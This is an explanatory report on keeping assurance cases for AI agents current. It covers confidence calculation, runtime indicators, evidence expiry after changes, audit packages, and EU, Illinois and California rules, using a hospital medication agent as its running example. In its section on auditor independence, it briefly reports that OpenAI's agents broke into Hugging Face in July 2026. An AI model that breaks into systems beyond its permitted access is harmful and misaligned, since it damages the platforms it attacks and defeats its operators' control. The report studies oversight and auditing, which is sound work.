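An error in the specification can weaken both arguments, because it can also lead to wrong decisions about whether a test passed. The model assumes that software is more likely to pass a proof against a faulty specification than against a correct one. The successful proof therefore raises the probability of a faulty specification from 0.04% to 3.7%, which outweighs the proof's benefit. Littlewood and Wright say that some of the numbers may be unrealistic and that they chose a conservative assumption about faulty specifications. Their result shows that counting supporting arguments is not a safe way to measure confidence, though it doesn't show how often a successful proof lowers confidence in practice.

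*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) shows how much confidence in a conclusion depends on the relationship between pieces of evidence. Suppose an assessor is 90%, 85% and 80% confident in three supporting claims. If all three must be true and nothing is known about how they are related, the doubts add up to 45%, which leaves at least 55% confidence in the main claim. If each claim independently removes doubts about the same conclusion, the doubts multiply to 0.3%, which leaves 99.7% confidence. The same three numbers can therefore support very different decisions, and an assessor can't tell from the numbers alone which calculation is right.

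Bloomfield and Rushby take an AI example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* by Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), who found it hard to put numbers on confidence but thought that trying could improve a safety case. The example is the claim that a company will take a dangerous AI function offline within a week. The company must detect a new kind of attack (48% estimated confidence), revise its safety case (81%) and then remove the system (56%). The doubts add up to more than 100%, which leaves a confidence of zero, while multiplying the confidences gives 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that multiplication is exact here, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

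Huang's rule for several requirements uses the same arithmetic as adding doubts, but applies it to rates of violation instead of an assessor's beliefs. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding doubts in general because the resulting confidence gets too low in a large argument. The ledger has the same drawback, as the 20 rules showed, but its sum is valid even when nobody knows how the violations are related.

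A single confidence figure can also hide a weak part of the argument. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and found that many could give high confidence to an argument with one very weak supporting claim among 19 strong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor should reject such an argument before calculating anything. The ledger keeps a separate entry for each requirement, so a weak entry remains visible.

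Other tools check the structure of the argument. In *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020) built a language for writing assurance cases that a computer can check for consistency and traceability, including where they combine proofs with informal evidence. They point out that no assurance case can be completely formal, because people have to judge whether the mathematical model matches the real system. People likewise have to judge whether the ledger's assumptions hold.

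The ledger also doesn't rank requirements by how much harm a violation would cause. In the telecom evaluation, the rule about ended contracts has the same status as the rule against combining text and a tool call in one message. The company has to decide which of the two should prevent a release.

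## Keeping assurance claims current after deployment

A ledger entry can become wrong without anyone editing it. When the hospital laboratory's software starts recording the time a result is filed instead of the time blood is drawn, the entry for the 60-minute rule still reads "established", although its evidence is based on the old timestamps. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) calls for automatically identifying which claims and evidence each such change affects and which evidence remains reusable. Software can do this only if someone has recorded how the evidence supports the claim, for example in an assurance case.

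### An assurance case for one requirement

Assurance cases go back to a number of serious accidents, starting with the one at the Windscale nuclear site in the late 1950s, as *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) recounts. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw them, the author starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the hospital's rule, a small case could look like this (the hospital's figures here and below are invented):

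- Top claim: the agent gives medication advice only on blood tests at most 60 minutes old
  - Timestamp claim: the time on each test is the time of the blood draw
    - Evidence: a comparison of 500 timestamps with the laboratory's own records
  - Coverage claim: all medication advice goes through the gate
    - Evidence: a test that tries to send advice on old data through every tool that can reach a patient
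  - Gate claim: the gate refuses advice if the blood test is more than 60 minutes old when the advice goes out
    - Evidence: scenarios with tests 59 and 61 minutes old, some with a delay between lookup and advice

The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels. For example, if the timestamps are right, the gate refuses old data, and nothing bypasses the gate, then no advice based on old data can reach a patient. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes two further elements. A side claim adds an assumption or justification the argument needs, such as that the laboratory's clock and the gate's clock agree. A defeater is a doubt about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

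One defeater for the hospital's claim is that the agent might take a potassium value from its own memory, where values have no timestamp. The hospital could respond by adding a fourth sub-claim, that the gate refuses advice based on values without a timestamp. It would then have to test that sub-claim too.

### Indicators that belong to a claim

Once patients use the agent, the hospital needs to check whether each sub-claim is still true. Makers of autonomous vehicles have the same problem, and the safety standard UL 4600 requires them to use safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) includes both a threshold and a claim in its definition, so a measurement that lacks either is only an ordinary performance indicator. Smooth cornering, for instance, is good for passengers but may have little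 to do with crashes.

The hospital could use these indicators:

| Claim | Measurement | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 200 blood tests a week, compared with the laboratory's records | More than 1% have the wrong time |
| Coverage | Advice in patients' inboxes that is missing from the gate's log | Any |
| Gate | Age of the data when advice went out, recalculated from the log | Any above 60 minutes |

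After the laboratory switches to filing times, the third indicator doesn't breach because it uses the same wrong times as the gate. Only the timestamp indicator breaches, so the hospital knows which part of the argument has failed and doesn't need to repeat the coverage test. The timestamp indicator won't always breach immediately. If the error affects one machine that produces 2% of the results, a weekly sample of 200 has about a 76% chance of causing a breach.

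Unlike a runtime monitor, an indicator may cover many runs together. Koopman and Kane give the example of a manufacturer whose claim allows for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident doesn't show that the claim is false, and the vehicle involved may not be able to do anything about it, so the manufacturer has to look at the history of the whole fleet. Indicators can be lagging, such as collisions, or leading, such as pedestrians that one sensor failed to detect. For a hospital, leading indicators are more useful because they can cross their thresholds before a patient is harmed.

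A company may also choose poor indicators or fail to respond to them. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds claims that the set of indicators is sufficient and that the company collects, analyses and responds to breaches. It proposes a second layer of indicators to check these claims. For example, the hospital might measure how many days pass between a breach and a decision.

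### Updating confidence from runtime evidence

Under Koopman and Kane's definition, a breach falsifies the claim. This is harsh when the measurement comes from a sample. Even if only 0.5% of timestamps are wrong, which is within the hospital's limit, the weekly sample will breach the threshold by chance about one week in twelve. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence that rises slowly and falls quickly.

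Subjective logic divides opinion about a claim into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. With $r$ observations for the claim and $s$ against it:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2} \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2} \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Uncertainty is 1 before any observations and shrinks as evidence accumulates. A claim with one success and one failure therefore has higher uncertainty than a claim with 1,000 of each, although both have a success rate of 50%.

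One example is the part of a driving system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. While the car drives, a monitor examines camera frames in windows of ten. A frame counts as a violation if the system misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If a window contains two violations, the update first adds the window's counts to the earlier ones. It then moves some belief to disbelief as a penalty, without changing the uncertainty.

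Herd and Heinemann make the penalty proportional to the disbelief from the window, using an operator from earlier work. In the simplest version, the share of belief that moves equals that disbelief, here one sixth. The calculation is then:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Window with two violations | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
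| After adding the counts | 0.955 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| After the penalty | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.001 |

Adding the counts changes little, because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. Herd and Heinemann therefore add the penalty, a deliberate departure from standard Bayesian statistics. A window without violations causes no penalty, so belief rises a little.

The number is useful as an alarm, but it isn't the probability that the system detects a cone. With the simple penalty, belief would take about 870 clean windows to recover from this one bad window. If every window contained two violations, belief would eventually fall below 2%, even though the system passed the check in 80% of frames. Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty to the test results because the test data may be poor. This would speed up the recovery, but someone has to choose how much uncertainty to add.

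The monitor also defines success too broadly. It counts a frame as a success even if the system misses 40% of the cones or there are no cones to detect. A long drive on a road without cones would therefore increase confidence that the system detects them. A hospital would make the same mistake if it counted conversations that didn't involve medication as evidence that its agent follows the medication rule. As with simulated tests, only cases where the rule applies should count.

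Herd and Heinemann tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. When the system missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden, belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. Belief rose in a drive without violations, and a short night drive provided too little evidence to remove all uncertainty. These results show that the update behaves as intended, but Herd and Heinemann didn't test whether a drop in belief is a better warning than a simple count of violations.

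The method also assumes that windows are independent, although consecutive windows may show the same cones. The simulator provides the true position of every cone, which a real car doesn't have. In a hospital, the true answers wouldn't be supplied automatically either, so someone would need to check a sample of the agent's advice against the laboratory's records. Nobody has yet reported using this method on a language-model agent.

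### Separate confidence for separate conditions

One confidence figure can also hide conditions in which the system performs badly. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate opinion for each combination of conditions, such as weather and time of day. They tested this on software that detects people in driving images:

| Conditions | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
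|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure looks precise because it is based on 24,650 people, but only 22 of them appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. The uncertainty is 0.083 for that condition and 0.0001 overall. An engineer could collect more foggy images or not allow the car to drive in such conditions.

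If the system isn't sure which situation it is in, CUBICS divides the evidence between the possible situations according to its confidence in each. When it is 80% confident of one situation and 20% of another, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second. In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 cycles, where the conditions were known, its estimated failure rates approached the true rates.

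CUBICS does not immediately penalize violations and never discounts old evidence, so a system that gets worse after years of good results would keep a high score for a long time. Herd and Heinemann's method reacts faster but would hide the fog problem. A company could combine the two, but it would need enough data for every condition. Five features with four values each create 1,024 situations, and most of them would have few observations or none.

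Like the cone method, CUBICS has been tried only on image recognition, where weather and lighting are obvious ways to divide the data. The equivalent conditions for an agent are less clear. A hospital might start with the patient's language, the urgency of the question and whether the patient or a relative is asking.

### Which evidence expires after a change

Indicators reveal a problem only after the evidence has become unreliable, but a hospital that knows about a change in advance can act before then. Traditional assurance cases assume that people manage a fairly stable system with fairly stable evidence, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that AI strains all these assumptions. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, asks whether the definition of a safety case is broken, because it refers to "a given operating environment" while real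 environments change and nobody can define them completely.

Evidence can stop being useful because it is no longer valid or because it no longer applies to the current situation, a distinction made in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026). Results from testing a trading agent in calm markets remain accurate, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade unsupervised during a crash.

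To decide what to do after a change, Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register that lists, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration tested, the components the evidence depends on and a date for review. The default response depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence depends on the changed component:

| Dependence | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
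| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support the existing approval until a set deadline, but can't support new decisions. If the evidence is invalid, the claim becomes unresolved. Evidence with no listed dependencies needs a retest after every change larger than a patch, so a company can't avoid retests by leaving the list empty.

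This saves a lot of retesting, but someone has to judge the size of a change before knowing its effects. The switch in the laboratory's timestamps could be a one-line patch. The default rules would require only a review, and the reviewer would have to notice what the line does. Srivastava also warns that the rules don't cover the combined effect of many small patches. He calls the defaults illustrative, and his only worked example is an invented refund agent.

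Each organisation has to declare its own dependencies. For the hospital's agent, reasonable choices would be:

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that can remain | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Scenario results and violation rates for the agent | Tests of the gate, its coverage and the timestamps | Keep the old model until the new one passes. If the supplier has withdrawn it, have nurses approve all advice |
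| Prompt | Results for behaviour the new wording could affect | The same tests as after a model change | Retest before release, and roll back if violations increase |
| Tool interface | Timestamp comparison and gate scenarios that use the tool | Results for tasks without the tool | Block advice that needs the tool until its tests pass |
| Permissions | Coverage test and hazard analysis | Timestamp comparison | Withhold new permissions until retested. Apply removals immediately, then check that the agent still does its job |
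| Data source | Timestamp comparison | Coverage test | Use the old source, or send questions to a nurse, until the comparison passes |
| Policy | Verdicts under the old rule | The logs | Put a stricter limit into the gate immediately, then recheck old runs and retest |
| Workload | Risk bounds for the earlier mix of patients | The gate's guarantee | Continue for existing groups and restrict use by new ones |

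Changing the model invalidates most of the evidence about the agent's behaviour but very little of the evidence about the gate, which is ordinary software. Claims about rules that a gate can enforce therefore take much less work to keep current than claims about goals that depend on the agent's judgement, such as calling a nurse when appropriate.

Rolling back the model does not always restore the tested deployment. If the new model has written notes into the agent's memory, restoring the old model creates an untested combination of model and memory. The hospital would have to restore the memory too, or at least check the notes.

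New restrictions must also apply to actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order is approved and queued, but new evidence leads to a lower trading limit before the order goes out. Shajari's system gives each set of permissions a version number and rejects orders approved under an earlier version. His prototype rejected such orders in tests with a simulated broker, but he did not test it in other domains.

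### Agents built by ordinary employees

Keeping assurance claims current depends on somebody being responsible for the agent. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that legal staff at a large aerospace company built without programming. Nobody could answer when asked how the company would detect that the agent had stopped working correctly, or who would get an alert. Such agents can fail even if no one edits them, for example when a permission expires or a supplier updates the model.

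Levy and Berger propose to register each agent with its owner, purpose, importance and dependencies. From this, software creates a readiness contract, a short list of conditions for using the agent. For an agent that extracts data from technical documents, the conditions are that:

- it can reach the documents and their search index
- typical searches return current and relevant material
- its tools run and return the expected fields
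- its output has the required structure
- it has a valid owner and someone to contact about problems

The software checks these conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes. If an unimportant agent fails, its owner gets a message. If the failing agent is one that people regularly use for work, an administrator gets an alert and can restrict its use until someone fixes it. Employees only have to describe what the agent should do, and don't need to know how to monitor software.

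Levy and Berger's prototype is a customised version of ChatGPT that reads a description of an agent and records of its work. They tested it on six scenarios, including a missing document, an error from a tool and an agent without an owner. It gave the expected answer each time, and when it couldn't verify how recent a source was, it reported the agent's readiness as unknown. But they wrote the scenarios and expected answers themselves, and six cases are too few to show how many faults the prototype would miss. It doesn't run continuously on its own, and because it is also based on a language model, it can fail in the same ways as the agents it checks.

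Passing these checks also doesn't show that an agent complies with a policy. An agent can reach all its documents, return correctly formatted output and still give bad legal advice. The contract needs specific test cases for each important requirement, which still requires somebody who can write them.

### Approving changes in advance

If every update required a new approval, companies would delay useful updates or avoid reporting them. Medical device regulators address this by letting a manufacturer describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies for approval. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's final guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and their likely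 impact. The agency reviews the plan with the application, and the manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new submission for each one. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains when changes outside the plan require a new submission.

A company could use the same structure for an agent, whether or not a regulator requires it. The hospital might plan an update to the model's next version. The method could be to rerun every scenario, apply violation limits fixed beforehand, and have nurses check the first 500 pieces of advice. The impact assessment would list the claims the update might weaken and explain how to restore the old version. If the update also gave the agent access to prescriptions, it would fall outside the plan and need a new decision.

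These plans are a precedent for the procedure, but they weren't designed for agents whose components belong to several companies. A manufacturer can't validate a change before release if its supplier alters a hosted model without telling anyone. The hospital would need a contract that guarantees fixed versions or advance notice, and could rerun a small set of scenarios every day to detect unannounced changes.

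### Criticisms of assurance cases

People who write an assurance case want to show that the system is acceptable, so they may look mainly for supporting evidence. *Assurance 2.0* acknowledges this risk of confirmation bias. Competent outside reviewers help, but they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly late in the work. The paper therefore recommends searching for defeaters throughout and writing a counter-case, which argues that the top claim is false. For the hospital, someone would try to show that the agent sometimes gives advice based on old blood tests, and might discover the test values in its memory. This works only if that person has enough time and is free to show that the claim is false.

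Numbers can make an argument look more certain than it is. Subjective logic partly answers this criticism by reporting uncertainty separately, but its formula calculates uncertainty only from the number of observations. The uncertainty of 0.0001 for all driving images would be just as low if every image came from one sunny street. People still have to judge whether the data resemble real use.

A company may also write its case mainly to get through a review. It can choose easy tests, leave out awkward claims or relax a threshold after a breach. Srivastava's rules are meant to limit this by fixing thresholds before testing. Where the possible harm is serious, they also require some evidence from outside the team that built the system, and approval by someone other than the evaluators and business owners. He admits that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if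 the tests were poor. Indicators protect better in one respect, because incidents in real use don't depend on how well the case is written, but the company still decides what to measure.

There is little evidence on whether assurance cases make systems safer. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes the question as unresolved and cites two reasons from Sujan and Habli, who study safety cases in healthcare. Industries mostly use safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, so it is hard to collect enough data to measure an effect. Industries also develop these cases in very different ways, which makes comparisons difficult.

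For agents, researchers could avoid the first problem by inserting faults. They could ask two groups of reviewers to examine the same deployment after a hidden change, such as the switch in timestamps, giving one group an assurance case and the other only test reports and logs. Comparing the share of faults each group found, and how long it took, would show whether the assurance case helps people notice that a claim has expired.

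## Audit packages, auditors and legal duties

Unlike the people who wrote the hospital's assurance case, an outside reviewer doesn't know why the gate exists or where the timestamps come from, and has to judge the case from the audit package.

### What a reviewer needs

For the medication agent, the package would have eight parts:

| Part | In the hospital's package | What the reviewer can't do without it |
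|---|---|---|
| Scope and version | The current model, prompt, tools, permissions, data sources and policy, each with its start date | Tell whether a test result belongs to this agent |
| Requirements with sources | The 60-minute rule, the hazard behind it, and the policy section and version | Judge whether the rule covers the hazard |
| Scenario results | All results, including failures, with the number of runs in which each rule applied | Distinguish a rule the agent followed from one that never came up |
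| Monitor specifications and error rates | The gate's formula, its outages and the share of inserted violations it caught | Interpret a month without alarms |
| Event records | Access to the whole log, from which the reviewer draws a sample | Check the hospital's summaries |
| Interventions and overrides | Each refusal, and each case in which staff released blocked advice | See whether staff still examine refusals |
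| Change history | Each change, the evidence it affected and the hospital's response | Find claims that should have expired |
| Open gaps | Untested requirements, and hazards with no requirement | Know what the claims leave out |

The reviewer, rather than the hospital, should choose the sample of event records. If a reviewer draws 300 of the year's medication runs at random, recalculates the age of the data and finds no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. This bound doesn't hold if the hospital picks the runs. Overrides are rare enough that the reviewer can read every one. If nurses released the advice after 95 of 100 refusals, within a few seconds each time, either the gate is much too strict or the nurses have stopped reading. A random sample of runs would probably contain too few overrides to reveal this pattern.

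### Tracing a claim down and an incident up

The reviewer checks a claim by tracing it to individual events. The hospital claims that version 14 of its agent gives medication advice only on blood tests at most 60 minutes old. One sub-claim is that the gate refuses older data, and the evidence for it includes last month's verdicts. The reviewer picks a verdict that allowed advice at 14:10. The verdict links to the blood test event, which shows that the blood was drawn at 13:25. The data were therefore 45 minutes old, and the verdict was correct.

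The reviewer then checks the laboratory's own records, because every earlier step used data from the hospital's log. Suppose the laboratory's record shows that a nurse drew the blood at 12:20. In that case, the data were 110 minutes old, and 13:25 was when they were filed.

If the same case reaches the hospital as a patient's complaint, staff have to trace it upwards from the advice to the verdict, the version of the rule and the sub-claims behind it. The gate did what its specification requires, and the advice went through the gate, so the gate claim and the coverage claim still hold. The timestamp claim fails, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the freshness claim and perhaps the claim, made elsewhere in the file, that nurses see urgent results within 30 minutes of the draw. Staff also have to find out when the laboratory changed its software and recheck every run since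 then.

Tracing in both directions requires each claim to list its evidence, each piece of evidence to list its verdicts, and each verdict to list its events. Tracing upward also requires an index from each component to the claims that depend on it. Sometimes an upward trace reaches no claim. For example, if the agent classed a dangerous symptom as routine and no requirement covers that error, no claim is false, but the hospital has found a hazard that belongs in the list of open gaps.

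*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) extends the chain upwards to the law. It links a regulation to a claim, then to a risk or policy, a control, the evidence and the audit, whose findings go back to management. When a control fails, an organisation with such a chain can see which legal duty is in doubt.

### A third-party assurance process

A package doesn't determine what the reviewer does with it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a procedure for outsiders. They call it assurance rather than an audit because it examines how a team built the system as well as what the system does, starts before release, and aims to improve the system rather than punish anyone. They set five design requirements for such a process:

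1. It examines both the process and its outcomes.
2. It covers every stage of the system's life and everyone involved.
3. It gives the assessor clear instructions.
4. It produces concrete recommendations.
5. There is evidence that it is usable and effective.

In their prototype, the assessor first finds a named person for each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and people affected by the system. A responsibility matrix shows which stages to ask each person about, and an interview protocol supplies the questions. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, then uses a maturity matrix to grade process and outcome separately for each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. For example, a team is lagging on organisational feasibility if it never considered how people do the task today. The final report gives the whole system one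 of four grades. The first is for inadequate access, so that a refusal of access isn't mistaken for a clean result.

Two of the researchers tried the process on a tool that tags business documents in a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. At the company, leaders had pushed for an AI project with little evidence that it was feasible, and the team hadn't properly consulted the intended users. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never deployed the tool. At the agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew about both projects. Kim and colleagues conclude that if money is short, an outside assessment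 is probably worth most when the organisation is still deciding what to build.

The trials only partly support the first design requirement. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so they tested the interviews but not the assessment of outcomes. They had also used the first interviews to design the maturity matrix, so only the housing tool was a fresh test. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and one housing worker doubted that people who need housing would understand the questions.

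Six experts also gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. They mostly found the process comprehensive and easy to learn, but one considered it too high-level and another thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. The US standards agency NIST and a research centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, helped fund the study.

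Neither system was an agent, as far as the descriptions show. Three experts wanted changes for companies that use somebody else's model, such as a separate role for whoever integrates it. The hospital is in this position, since nobody on its staff can answer questions about how the supplier trained the model.

### Can periodic audits keep up with agents?

Lupo and colleagues argue that document-based audits can't keep pace with agents. Agents change quickly, behave differently from run to run and can start further agents, while an auditor reviews one system at a time, mostly after the fact. There are too few auditors with too little time, and too little of the evidence is in a form they can use. Lupo and colleagues point to cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to posture management, which continuously measures whether their protections work.

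They propose the same for AI. Software would convert the output of many tools into successes and failures, then combine these into a status for each claim, system and organisation. They reviewed 13 frameworks for auditing AI and found that these centred on documents and lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that agents need. Their own framework reached the level they call "posture-ready", but they had derived the benchmark from their own model of assurance.

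Janssen reaches a similar conclusion from Ashby's law of requisite variety, the cybernetic principle that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to correct. An audit at one point in time acts once, while a fleet of agents keeps producing new behaviour. Janssen presents this as an application of the law, not a proof.

The argument is convincing for evidence about behaviour, because an annual report on the hospital's agent is out of date as soon as someone changes the prompt. But interviews revealed that the document-tagging team was building something its users didn't want, which continuous measurement would not have shown. Much of what Kim and colleagues ask about, such as who is responsible for the system and why it exists, changes slowly enough for a yearly review. The hospital could therefore use software to recheck the scenarios and indicators after every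 change, and ask an outside reviewer once a year whether these are still the right things to measure.

Reducing every result to success or failure also hides how often each rule applied. A continuous signal does not help if it measures the wrong thing, as the gate's indicator did after the laboratory's change.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has the most detailed duties for deployed systems. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems and bind two parties: the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. In outline, the text adopted in 2024 requires the following:

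| Article | Who | Duty | Part of the assurance stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life, and test against measures and thresholds set beforehand | Hazards, requirements, scenarios |
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation before release and keep it current | Audit package |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Event record |
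| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand it, intervene and override it | Interventions and overrides |
| 17 | Provider | Run a quality management system, with procedures for testing and for managing changes | Change history, revalidation |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs | Runtime monitoring |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release | Indicators, field data |

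Each part of the stack has a legal counterpart, but the articles don't expressly require a company to trace a requirement through every part. A provider could have a sound risk file, a large test suite and complete logs, but no way to connect them. Janssen considers Article 14 a stronger basis for demanding useful records than the logging duty in Article 12, because a record isn't evidence that effective oversight was possible if it can't show whether a person could have intervened.

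Because the duties are divided, a hospital that buys its agent has the logs while the vendor has the test results, so neither can assemble the audit package alone. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A hospital that keeps them only that long will have no logs from the first half of the year to show an annual auditor.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the regulation postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as recruitment, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, a delay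 of a year.

An agent that advises patients on medication probably belongs to the second group, because software with a medical purpose usually counts as a medical device. The phone company's agent is probably not high-risk, so none of the duties in the table would apply to it, even if it often breaks the rule about ended contracts.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these articles into specifications that a company can check. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and did not release a draft on quality management for public comment until October 2025. Without a listed standard, a provider can still comply, but it has to defend its own reading of words like "appropriate".

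### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further on outside review, but its law covers models rather than deployed agents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York have similar transparency laws but no audit requirement.

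The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follows it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Wrong advice to one patient is far outside this definition, so a favourable audit of the model's developer would not be evidence for the hospital's claim about blood tests.

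Some of the law's details nevertheless resemble parts of the assurance stack. The framework must state how the developer decides whether its changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures, which is a revalidation trigger. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format so that others can verify their claims more easily. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it occurred, which leaves little time for tracing by hand.

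The Act limits the audit to its section on frameworks and transparency, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor needn't check whether the developer's reports reached the state on time. The auditor must still examine how the developer responds to incidents, because the framework has to cover that. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

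### Binding, guiding and voluntary rules

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The law covers systems as well as models, so it could include agents. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly doesn't require any company to hire such an organisation. Under AB 1405, nobody may offer or conduct a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

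| Instrument | Force | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployed systems in high-risk uses |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Large developers of frontier models |
| California AB 1405 | Binding from 2029 | Auditors |
| California SB 813 | Law that creates a voluntary scheme | Auditors of systems and models |
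| FDA guidance on change control plans | Guidance | Medical devices that use AI |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance | Organisations that build or use AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard with certification | An organisation's management of AI |

The White House accord of September 2026, under which six technology companies promised outside auditors, is voluntary too.

The general NIST and ISO documents help a company organise its work, but they don't define what an agent's records must contain. Janssen notes that the NIST framework specifies no runtime evidence, and that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how a management system operates. A hospital could hold the certificate even if its logs omit the time of the blood draw. Work on agents specifically is at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST asked for public comments on how to secure AI agents, but a request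 for comments doesn't set requirements that an auditor can check.

### Independence, competence and access

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The law forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. California's SB 813 also lets the assessed company pay, at reasonable market rates, but the state can suspend or end an organisation's designation for conflicts of interest or misleading reports. Under AB 1405, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

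Such rules may not cover less obvious kinds of dependence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on Senator Jerry McNerney's office's website. It isn't clear that free access would count as a financial interest under the Illinois law. METR also used a model from the same family as those in the attack, and a related model may overlook the same things as the agents it examines. Auditors of agents will often face both problems, since nobody can read tens of thousands of trajectories without a model's help.

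Auditors' competence is hard to specify while the field has few agreed methods. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Kim and colleagues found that assessors also need to be able to rephrase technical questions so that a housing worker can answer them. Reviewing the hospital's agent would require an understanding of both temporal rules and blood tests, so it would probably take a team.

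The Illinois law gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Auditors can work under these conditions if they can run their own checks on the developer's machines. If they can only read documents, they can't recalculate any verdicts, and without notes they will find it hard to defend their conclusions later.

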